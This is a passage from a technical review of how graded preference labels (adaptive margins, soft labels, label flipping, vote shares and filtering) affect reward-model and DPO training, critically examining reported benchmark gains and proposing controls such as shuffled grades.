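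In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the estimated strength was −5.86. To check the estimates, the researchers sorted validation pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4's choice matched the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest strengths, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

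They then trained reward models in four new ways:

- Label flipping swaps the winner and loser on a fixed share of pairs with the lowest strength, and keeps hard labels throughout.
- Adaptive margins use each pair's estimated strength as its margin.
- A combined version flips labels and then adds margins.
- Soft labels set each pair's label to the logistic function of its strength.

Adaptive margins also reduce the effect of bad labels. The "tough one" pair gets a margin of −5.86, so when the two responses have equal rewards, the slope of the loss is only 0.003, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. The soft-label version is called "label smoothing using adaptive margin", but its loss contains no margin. The loss is lowest when the new model's reward difference equals the average difference across the original ten models, so the new model learns to imitate an ensemble.

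The researchers trained the policies from Llama-2-7B using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. GPT-4-turbo compared each policy with one trained against an ordinary hard-label reward model, on 100 test prompts per task. The table gives wins, ties and losses.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries, familiar source | Summaries, new source |
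|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Adaptive margins | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 |
| Flipping and margins | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

On harmlessness, soft labels won by a wide margin, but label flipping, which uses only hard labels, did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting which response was labelled as better. On helpfulness, no method had a clear advantage. Even the largest lead, 28 wins to 16, would arise by chance about one time in ten.

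Grading did best on summaries in this experiment. Margins won 65 to 25 on familiar sources, compared with only 53 to 42 for flipping, and adding flipping to the margins changed little. The researchers attribute this to cleaner labels in the summary data, which leave less for flipping to correct. But margins also enlarge rewards, so the policy may simply have moved further from its starting point under the same KL weight.

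Results on general benchmarks give little reason to prefer grades over flipping. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the hard-label policy scores 50 by definition. Soft labels scored 55.3, flipping 55.2, margins 53.8 and the combination 52.0. The soft-label policy's answers were the longest, averaging 386 tokens compared with 338 for the hard-label policy, and judges may favour longer answers.

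Overfitting may have contributed to the hard-label policy's losses. The ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, both on the original validation labels and on labels that GPT-4 had checked. The reward models trained with flipped or soft labels stayed stable. If the policy trained against a reward model from after the peak, stopping the reward model's training earlier might have narrowed the gap.

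The extra information in all four methods came from ten additional reward models, not from people. The baseline used no additional models, and combining reward models can be useful in itself, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues. A fairer baseline would have optimised a policy against the average score of the ten hard-label models.

### Margins and weights in direct training

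In 2024, Wang and colleagues adapted the plain, margin and scaled losses to DPO and used them to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, which includes human ratings of preference strength. To get DPO's implied reward for a response, take its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, and multiply the difference by the KL weight. Each loss uses differences in this implied reward as it would use differences in a reward model's scores.

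The table also includes two reinforcement learning runs. MT Bench scores answers out of ten, and AlpacaEval 2 gives a length-controlled win rate. GPT-4-Turbo is the judge on all three benchmarks.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
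| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three DPO policies score within 0.3 points of each other on Arena Hard, where each score has a 95% interval of nearly three points either way. Their AlpacaEval scores differ by less than one standard error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled version performs best and that this shows the importance of modelling preference strength. The only support for this conclusion is the scaled version's 0.08-point lead on MT Bench, which they also used to choose checkpoints.

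The experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference between the losses. All three DPO policies scored below the starting model on Arena Hard, although the intervals overlap, so training on these pairs produced no visible gain there that a better loss could increase. The tuned KL weight also differed, at 0.01 for the plain loss and 0.001 for the other two.

Both reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, so they show the effect of the algorithm rather than the loss. Wang and colleagues had trained that reward model with the scaled loss, then moved its weights further in the same direction as training had. One run used PPO and the other used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, which judged each response against the average reward of three others to the same prompt. The policy trained with REINFORCE scored 26.4 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with PPO.

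A larger set of DPO runs showed bigger differences between losses, but the ranking of the losses depended on the length of training. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. They used the score differences as margins in one version and as weights in another. They also tested a constant margin of 1, which is a useful control because it carries no information about preference strength.

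Their own method asks annotators to compare two preferences and say which is stronger. Suppose people prefer A to B and C to D, and an annotator says that the preference for A is the stronger one. The reward difference between C and D then becomes the margin for A and B:

$$-\log\sigma\big[(r_A - r_B) - (r_C - r_D)\big]$$

Training treats the second difference as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by ranking C below D. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10, because training was unstable without a limit.

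This design weights pairs as well as giving them margins. When the researchers drew two preferences at random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others served as A and B about nine times as often as one stronger than only 10%. They also tried a version in which every preference served as A and B equally often.

The gold judge was UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 sampled prompts. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs after one pass over the data, and win rates against plain DPO after one and two passes.

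| Loss | Accuracy, one pass | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – | – |
| Constant margin | 71.2% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Score-difference margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Scaled | 72.1% | 53.7% | 59.5% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | – |
| Compared preferences, even | 80.0% | 57.8% | – |

After one pass, score-difference margins beat the constant margin by 6.4 points, far more than the variation among the six runs of each method. The two methods ranked the same way with an 8-billion-parameter model. The gain appears to come from grading, although the two versions may also differ in average margin size. Setting the constant margin to the average score difference would have separated the effect of grading from that of margin size.

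After two passes the order reversed, with the scaled loss doing best, the constant margin second and score-difference margins worst. A developer who compared the losses after only one pass would therefore have chosen score-difference margins. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell for all three losses on the second pass, even where the win rate rose.

Comparing preferences produced a slightly higher win rate than score-difference margins, 62.4% against 61.3%. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rates were 14.2% and 12.4%. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000, and the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%. Asking which of two preferences is stronger may therefore yield more usable information than a rating scale, though no humans made these comparisons.

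A noise experiment by Chittepu and colleagues complicates this conclusion. They corrupted the comparisons, most often where the two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise setting, even two preferences whose strengths differed by four points kept the correct label only 56% of the time. The random version still beat plain DPO in 59% of contests at that setting, compared with 56% at the lowest. The even version's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% as the noise increased.

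If information about strength had produced most of the gain, near-random comparisons should have removed it, but they did not. Some of the benefit probably comes from another part of the method, such as margins that grow during training. Strength may still contribute, because flipping comparisons uniformly at random lowered the win rate in a separate test.

### Soft labels in direct training

Experiments with soft labels show a sharper contrast between methods. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares three versions of DPO on identical pairs. The researchers asked PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, which response was better, and used the probability of its answer, averaged over both orders of presentation, as the soft label. They rounded the same probabilities to make the hard labels, so each pair had the same winner in every run and only the use of the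 probability changed.

One version, conservative DPO, applies the ordinary soft-label loss to the implied rewards. The new version, geometric averaging, multiplies the reward difference by 2q − 1, where q is the soft label for the preferred response:

$$-\log\sigma\big[(2q-1)D\big]$$

With geometric averaging, a label of 0.5 removes the pair from training, and a label of 1 gives ordinary DPO. For labels in between, the loss keeps falling as D grows, so it has no calibrated optimum. The method is therefore closer to weighting pairs by preference strength than to using a soft-label loss.

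With q = 0.75, both graded losses push D upwards with a force of 0.25 at D = 0, half the force of a hard label. At D = 1.1, the soft-label loss is at its optimum and exerts no force, while geometric averaging still pushes D upwards with a force of 0.18. At D = 3, the soft-label loss pulls D back down with a force of 0.20, while geometric averaging still pushes it up with a force of 0.09.

The policies were versions of PaLM 2-XS. The table gives their win rates against reference answers from the larger PaLM 2-L, then from GPT-4. For the last two rows, the researchers changed the mix of labels to make moderate preferences more common.

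| Task | Hard labels | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% / 4.0% | 17.2% / 3.8% | 19.3% / 4.7% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% / 16.2% | 83.3% / 16.1% | 88.9% / 19.8% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% / 41.0% | 75.0% / 39.5% | 77.7% / 43.3% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% / 66.2% | 76.0% / 35.7% | 85.5% / 72.4% |
| Plans, strongest labels removed | 84.8% / 67.6% | 68.6% / 44.6% | 86.9% / 72.4% |
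| Plans, mostly weak labels | 82.8% / 65.9% | 73.2% / 46.2% | 84.3% / 68.9% |

The ordinary soft-label loss did worse than hard labels in 11 of 12 comparisons, in one case by 30 points. Geometric averaging used the same preference information but did better than hard labels in all 12, usually by two to five points.

These gains come with several qualifications. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, judged the results and helped to select the checkpoints, so a policy that learned PaLM 2-L's particular preferences would look better than one that learned general quality. The researchers trained each policy only once, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The KL weight was usually 0.3 for geometric averaging and 0.1 for the other two methods. In a sweep on the planning task, those values worked best for geometric averaging and hard labels.

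Soft labels did less damage with IPO than with DPO, so the steep losses under DPO are not a general consequence of soft labels. IPO, proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, trains the policy towards a fixed, finite reward difference even when the label is hard. The soft-label version multiplies that target by 2q − 1. The two versions were within five points of each other on every task, and the hard-label version was ahead in eight of 12 comparisons. The geometric-averaging version of IPO, which weights the pairs instead, again beat both.

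The researchers also ran an online version, which is closer to reinforcement learning, on the planning task. The policy wrote two new responses to each prompt, and the probability that one was better came from a separate reward model in one run and from the policy's own implied rewards in another. Geometric averaging did best in both settings. Hard labels did especially badly with the policy's own rewards, because rounding turns an uncertain judgement about two similar responses into a confident label.

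Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, used soft labels that the policy infers during training. Their method assumes that annotators report the group's preference correctly with some probability a. If the policy currently gives the annotator's choice a probability p, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)}$$

This w becomes the soft label, and the method updates its estimate of a during training. With a = 0.9, a pair at p = 0.5 gets a label of 0.90, while a pair at p = 0.05, where the policy strongly disagrees with the annotator, gets 0.32. The force on the second pair is w − p, or 0.27, compared with 0.95 for a hard label. This gives mistaken labels far less influence, but it does the same to correct labels that the policy has yet to learn from.

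Cao and colleagues applied the method to four direct training losses and two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The method improved every reported win rate. For DPO, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 12.4% to 14.7% with Mistral and from 23.4% to 28.8% with Llama.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the initial value of a, as these Mistral results show:

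| Initial reliability | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 12.3% |
| 0.90 | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 12.4% |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 11.8% |

The main comparison used 0.90, the best value on these same benchmarks. At the other values, the AlpacaEval gain shrinks from 7.0 points to between 2.4 and 2.9, and the Arena-Hard gain disappears. Two or three points is a better estimate of the AlpacaEval gain without tuning on the test. Like iterative data smoothing, the method needs no strength ratings or repeated votes, so its results support softening doubtful labels but provide little evidence about whether to pay annotators for grades.

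### Classification accuracy and response quality

In two of these experiments, the policy that ranked held-out pairs most accurately produced worse responses than other policies. In Chittepu and colleagues' comparison, the even version of their method ranked 80.0% of pairs correctly, almost eight percentage points more than any other, but its win rate of 57.8% was lower than those of the random version and score-difference margins.

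They found that it classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but mistakes on strong preferences reduce response quality more. For example, if a change in training corrects eight pairs whose responses differ by 0.1 in gold reward and reverses one whose responses differ by 2, accuracy on 100 test pairs rises by seven points. But choosing the response that the reward model scores higher in every pair now gives a total gold reward that is 1.2 lower.

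This supports the view of Meta's researchers that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most. But the scaled loss, which emphasises such pairs, had the lowest win rate in the table after one pass, so emphasising strong preferences was evidently not enough by itself.

In the PaLM experiment, the soft-label loss had the best average accuracy at classifying pairs but produced the weakest planning policies. All three versions of DPO classified pairs well when the responses came from the same sources as the training data. The hard-label policy's accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 61.6% on pairs that included a GPT-4 response, and to 66.3% on pairs that included a GPT-3.5 response.

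The researchers explain this with a simulated choice among 100 options whose true reward rises steadily from one end to the other. Most of the training data lie near the 20th and 70th options. The soft-label loss learns the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still gives its highest probability to an option with low reward, because the data contained many options near it. Hard labels exaggerate the reward differences and move the policy towards better options. The researchers argue that an accurate model of preferences can still lead to poor text, because the language models always chose the most probable next token.

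Reward scale is another possible explanation. The simulated soft-label policy has accurate rewards but moved too little, and lowering η would also move it towards the high-reward options. The language-model runs may have had the same problem, since the soft-label and hard-label versions used the same KL weight. Tuning that weight separately for the soft-label loss would show how much of its 30-point deficit came from the policy moving too little.

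### Overoptimisation in the training curves

The same PaLM study found that the implied reward gap between preferred and rejected responses grew more slowly with geometric averaging than with hard labels, and concludes that geometric averaging suppresses overoptimisation. However, this gap is only a proxy reward. The soft-label loss limited the gap most, but policies trained with that loss usually did worse than those trained with hard labels.

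Chittepu and colleagues come closer to measuring overoptimisation because they used a separate gold judge. They tracked both KL divergence and UltraRM win rate over the course of training, though the win rates in their main comparison are for finished policies that may have moved different distances. They also varied the amount of training directly. Starting from 7,500 preferences, they built between one and 16 comparisons per preference and trained on all of them. These are the resulting win rates against plain DPO:

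| Comparisons per preference | Random version | Even version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 71% | 68% |
| 4 | 77% | 77% |
| 8 | 77% | 75% |
| 16 | 72% | 69% |

Quality rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, although here it is plotted against the amount of training rather than KL divergence. Quality declined in both versions beyond eight comparisons per preference, so this form of grading did not prevent the decline. The drop was slightly smaller in the random version.

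The researchers highlight their method's 17-point lead over score-difference margins, which won 60% with the same 7,500 preferences. For that result, their method trained on four times as many examples. When it used one comparison per preference, so that the two training sets were equal in size, it won 57% or less and did worse than score-difference margins.

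## Other explanations for a measured benefit

Chittepu and colleagues' method led score-difference margins by 17 points, but the lead disappeared when both methods trained on the same number of examples. Such differences in training are easy to overlook because changing the labels usually changes other things too. The softer labels may come from a stronger model, or from five annotators instead of one. Researchers may also have discarded the pairs that people disagreed about. Any of these can raise or lower a score even if the grades themselves have no effect.

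### Labels from a stronger model

A small reward model trained on a large one's soft labels also gains some of the large model's knowledge, an effect called knowledge distillation. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the large model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and RewardBench was also where the finer labels helped the much smaller models most.

The binary baseline in that experiment partly deals with this problem. Liu and colleagues drew each binary label at random from the teacher's probability, so both students learned from the same teacher and their labels had the same expected value on every pair. The student with exact labels must therefore have done better because its labels were more precise, not because it had a better teacher.

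The experiment did not test whether either student would beat one trained on all the dataset's own labels. About a quarter of the sampled labels went to the response that the teacher scored lower, whereas the original labels never did. A developer with this dataset would therefore start from cleaner hard labels than the baseline used. The nearest substitute is the run without ties, in which every label went to the original winner. It used only 32,768 pairs, yet its RewardBench accuracy roughly matched that of the run with sampled labels on more than twice as many. A run on all the original labels would show how much the teacher's probabilities add.

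The student also learns the teacher's preferences faster from precise labels. From one label of 0.65 and another of 0.75, it can learn that the first pair is more evenly matched. It would take about 80 sampled votes per pair to distinguish the two reliably by their averages. People can't state a population's preference to two decimal places, so the experiment shows what grading can do under much better conditions than human annotation offers.

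Liu and colleagues prove that a teacher's labels are less noisy than the original ones, but the proof assumes that the teacher would be right on average across many retrainings on fresh labels. Their teacher had also trained on the 1,024 pairs held out from the students, so its labels could carry information about the test.

Another useful control would be to round the teacher's probabilities to 1 or 0, so that the student learns which response the teacher rates higher but not how confident the teacher is. The 2024 experiments with PaLM 2-L's labels included this control. Geometric averaging beat the rounded labels, but the ordinary soft-label loss usually did not. This is decent evidence that a model's confidence can be useful, though human grades may carry less information.

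### Five votes on one pair or one vote on five

An exact probability is the label that an unlimited panel of annotators would produce, whereas real projects pay for each vote. Averaging five votes on a pair instead of taking one cuts the variance of its label by four-fifths, but the four extra votes could have labelled four other pairs.

Suppose a reward model has to learn how often people prefer an answer with sources to one without. On average, 75% of people prefer the answer with sources, but the true share varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points because the answers also differ in other ways. The table shows how precisely different sets of votes would estimate the average.

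| Votes collected | Total votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 1.37 points |
| Five votes on each of 1,000 pairs | 5,000 | 0.74 points |
| One vote on each of 5,000 pairs | 5,000 | 0.61 points |

Vote shares nearly halve the error if the first two rows are compared. With a fixed budget, the comparison is between the last two rows, and vote shares increase the error by about a fifth. Extra votes on a pair average out differences between voters, but averaging out differences between pairs requires more pairs.

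Repeated votes make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or when a team wants to know which pairs divide people. They also help the team spot careless annotators. But these are separate benefits, and spotting careless annotators could also help a run trained on hard labels.

The HelpSteer2 preference data required roughly 30,000 judgements or more, with three to five annotators on each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotation cost doesn't bias Wang and colleagues' comparison of losses, because every loss used the same pairs. However, the comparison can't show whether the annotation budget would have been better spent on one judgement for each of some 30,000 pairs.

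Comparing whole datasets doesn't settle the question either. At least three annotators gave each response the ratings collected alongside these preferences, compared with one in the original HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had more conversational prompts, and its responses came from a much wider range of models, so the extra annotators may explain only a small part of the 22.7-point difference.

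Li and colleagues' comparison of model judges held the budget equal but changed the training method along with the labels. A cleaner experiment would train two reward models with the same loss, one on vote shares and the other on single votes for several times as many pairs.

### Filtering out disagreement

Vote shares differ most from hard labels on pairs where people disagree, and projects often remove these pairs. Filtering of the HelpSteer2 preferences removed 10% of tasks because raters disagreed widely and another 22% because the average rating rounded to zero. On every remaining pair, a vote share based on the retained ratings would be 100%, the same as a hard label.

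The filter can also cause overconfidence. When a pair has exactly three annotators, the filter keeps it only if all three choose the same response. If 75% of the population prefers A, all three agree 44% of the time, and 96% of those agreements are on A. Training on many such pairs therefore pushes the predicted probability towards 0.96, compared with 0.84 for unfiltered majority labels. For a 60–40 split, the labels that remain favour A 77% of the time.

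Filtering the votes makes reward models overconfident. Any loss that keeps the rewards small would partly undo this overconfidence, even if its grades were meaningless, so better calibration alone doesn't show that the grades helped. Collecting fresh, unfiltered votes and fitting a temperature to each model would show whether the grades contributed anything more.

The original ratings had already gone through several rounds of filtering. If the first three annotators disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness, the contractor recruited two more, and the team kept the three ratings in closest agreement. The contractor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which can exclude careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. In all, the filtering excluded about half the annotations.

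Wang and colleagues tested how filtering the preference data affected their best training recipe, which used the scaled loss. RewardBench accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they put back the tasks on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3% when they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three that agreed most closely. They conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better. Removing the disputed tasks improved accuracy by about as much as replacing the plain loss with the scaled loss, though these are single runs.

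However, the disputed pairs were added back with a winner attached. For example, a pair might have ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The votes are split evenly, so a vote-share label would be 0.5. But the three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, average 1.33, which rounds to a label of "slightly better" for the second response. The test shows that disputed pairs can do harm when their labels leave out the dispute, but it gives little evidence of how they would affect a model trained on the actual split.

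The scaled loss and geometric averaging also act as mild filters, because both give less weight to close pairs. If either beats a hard-label run that weights every pair equally, the benefit might come from relying less on doubtful pairs. A control for this is to drop the pairs with the lowest grades from the hard-label run. If that run then performs as well, the ratings are useful for choosing pairs, and the more complicated loss is unnecessary.

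### When filtering favours hard labels

An experiment with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole response, shows how much a comparison can depend on filtering. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled steps automatically by having a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. The soft label was the fraction of completions that reached the right answer. The hard label was 1 if any of them did and 0 otherwise.

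In an early pair of runs, hard and soft labels performed similarly. Choosing the best of eight solutions gave an average accuracy of 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, both scored 40.2.

The researchers then built a set of 3 million examples and asked another language model to check each solution. They kept an example only if the judge and the eight completions agreed on where the first error was, which left 1.5 million. They found no significant difference between hard and soft labels before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests afterwards.

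Soft labels are at a disadvantage here because they measure the chance of future success. Suppose a step is correct but the rest of the problem is hard, so only two of the eight completions succeed. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. If the judge also marks the step correct, the filter keeps the example, and the soft-label model learns to give a correct step a low score. Now suppose a step is wrong but one completion reaches the right answer by luck. The hard label is again 1, but the judge marks the step wrong, so the filter removes the example. The filter therefore removes many errors in the hard labels but doesn't fix the main problem with the soft labels.

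Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that eight completions give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. When the true chance is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points. Performance also got worse as they raised the success rate required for a hard label of 1. This again suggests that the fraction of successful completions depends more on the difficulty of the remaining work than on whether the step is correct.

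The two runs also used different losses. The hard-label models were trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the soft-label models with squared error. Cross-entropy accepts fractional labels, so the researchers could have used it for both.

The experiment shows that a filter designed around one kind of label can determine which kind performs better. It does not show that vote shares would perform worse than hard labels after filtering, because a step in a calculation is either correct or incorrect, whereas 0.6 is the right target for a 60–40 pair if the task is to predict how people divide. Studies of graded preferences would be more convincing if they reported results both before and after filtering.

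### Ratings of single responses

Graded labels can also come from a different annotation task. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities before comparing the two responses. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained by regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, about the same as with the scaled loss (92.7%) and better than with the plain loss (91.5%). They conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in the annotations.

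Regression might beat the plain loss for at least two other reasons. One is that it can use tied pairs. If both responses to a prompt have a helpfulness of 3, a regression model can train on both, while a loss that requires a preferred response can't use the pair. The regression model trained on about 20,300 responses, compared with 13,532 in the preference pairs.

The regression model also trained for longer. Wang and colleagues made two passes over the ratings and only one over the preferences, so the regression model processed about three times as many responses in total. They list 24 node-hours of compute for a regression model and 8 for a Bradley-Terry model, with eight GPUs per node. Matching the two runs would mean training the regression model for one pass on only the untied pairs, or giving ties a label of 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry run.

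Wang and colleagues argued in the original *HelpSteer2* paper that ratings for several qualities make training more efficient. A model that predicts verbosity separately, for example, is less likely to confuse length with quality. The later results don't support this. Regression on all five qualities scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below regression on helpfulness alone, even though the researchers tuned the weights for combining the five predictions on the same benchmark.

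Ratings and preference annotations seem to capture slightly different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training the helpfulness regression model further with the scaled loss. Its score rose from 93.0% to 93.7% when they used the preference annotations, but was 92.9% when they used pairs made from the differences between ratings.

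This is one of the better controls in the literature because the responses, starting model and loss stay the same. It suggests that comparing responses captures something that people's separate ratings miss. It doesn't show that preference strength caused the benefit, since the comparisons also supply winners for pairs that the ratings leave tied. The model had also already trained on the ratings, so it had less to learn from seeing them again as pairs.

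Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 chat models with both approaches. Their set-up has the same imbalance, with one pass over binary preferences and two over ratings of five qualities. They also combined the five predictions using the weights that best ranked the pairs in a preference validation set, so their regression models had some access to pairwise labels. A difference between the two approaches here could come from the extra ratings, the ties, the extra pass or the loss.

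Differences in the starting model are another source of error. The study's main finding was that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench performance by up to 14%. Scores also varied with the training stage of the starting model. Within one 8-billion-parameter Llama family, reward models scored 72.9% when built on the raw pretrained model, 84.2% when built on a version fine-tuned on example responses, and 81.6% and 80.2% when built on the next two stages. A graded reward model can therefore beat a published baseline by several points just because it started from a better checkpoint, which makes comparisons with downloaded reward models hard to interpret.

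### Margins and smoothing without grades

A margin or soft label changes training even if its value is unrelated to how people feel about the pair. The clearest example is *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models for role-playing chatbots using fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities: whether a response fits what the character should know, and how engaging it is. The experts chose the winner of each pair, and the reward model computed the margin itself.

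The reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts text, so it can calculate how likely it would be to write each response. The Act-Adaptive Margin is

$$M = \log \pi(\text{chosen}) - \log \pi(\text{rejected})$$

where π is that likelihood. If the model finds the chosen response more natural, M is positive and the loss asks for a larger reward difference. If it finds the rejected response more natural, M is negative and the pair has less influence. Like the margins based on ten extra reward models, this one tends to discount labels that look implausible.

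Fang and colleagues also added a small language-modelling term to the loss to preserve the model's ability to write in character. The table gives agreement with human labels, averaged over familiar and new characters. For the last row, the researchers also used the reward model to select and label additional training pairs.

| Training | Fits the character | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
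| Adaptive margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Adaptive margin and language-modelling term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, with additional pairs | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The margin alone added 8.5 and 6.4 points without any human grades. The team also used each reward model to choose pairs for direct preference optimisation of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, the policy scored 3.25 before this training, 3.26 after training with the plain-loss reward model, and 3.58 after training with the reward model that used the adaptive margin and language-modelling term.

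The gain is far larger than the half-point Meta got from human grades, but the plain baseline was unusually weak. Its accuracy on characters absent from the training data was 50.8% and 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Fang and colleagues trained for two passes at twice the highest learning rate that Ahrabian and colleagues tried for Bradley-Terry models of similar size. The baseline may have overfitted, in which case anything that restrained training could have helped.

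The margin may also depend on length. As written, Fang and colleagues' formula sums the log-probabilities of all the words, so a longer rejected response usually produces a larger margin. They also did not report results for the plain loss with the language-modelling term but no margin, so the effect of that term alone is unknown.

Simpler controls use the same margin or label for every pair. Chittepu and colleagues used a constant margin, and Kim and colleagues used uniform label smoothing. These controls work best when their average strength matches that of the graded run. For example, if a project's soft labels average 0.80, the fair comparison is a label of 0.80 for every pair. A label of 0.90 would allow larger reward differences, so any advantage of the graded run might come from the amount of smoothing.

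### Shuffling the grades

Even a well-matched constant differs from real grades, which vary. A stricter control keeps every winner the same but shuffles the strengths at random among the pairs. If four pairs have strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 2, the shuffled version might give them 1, 2, 3 and 1. Both runs then have the same mix of margins or soft labels and the same amount of training, and they differ only in whether the strengths are matched to the pairs they were given for.

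If training with shuffled grades beats training with the plain loss, margins or softer labels help for reasons unrelated to the grades. If training with the real grades beats training with shuffled ones, the grades contain useful information about the pairs.

With the scaled loss, shuffling the grades should do slight harm because random weights waste data. If 43% of pairs have a weight of 1 and the rest are split equally between 2 and 3, then by a standard approximation, randomly weighted training is equivalent to equally weighted training on about 83% as much data. Researchers should therefore also keep the plain run to test whether a developer gains anything from the grades, and use the shuffled run to find out why.

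In Chittepu and colleagues' noise experiment, which comes close to this control, their method still beat plain DPO when its comparisons of preference strength were nearly random. Afsharrad and colleagues' test with random grades is less informative because it also randomised which response won.

One shuffled run could do well or badly by chance, so a proper test needs several. With 19 different shuffles and one run on the real grades, the real grades would come first only one time in 20 if they carried no information. Wang and colleagues list 8 node-hours for a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, so 20 runs would take about 160 node-hours and require no new annotations. An 8-billion-parameter model would need much less compute.
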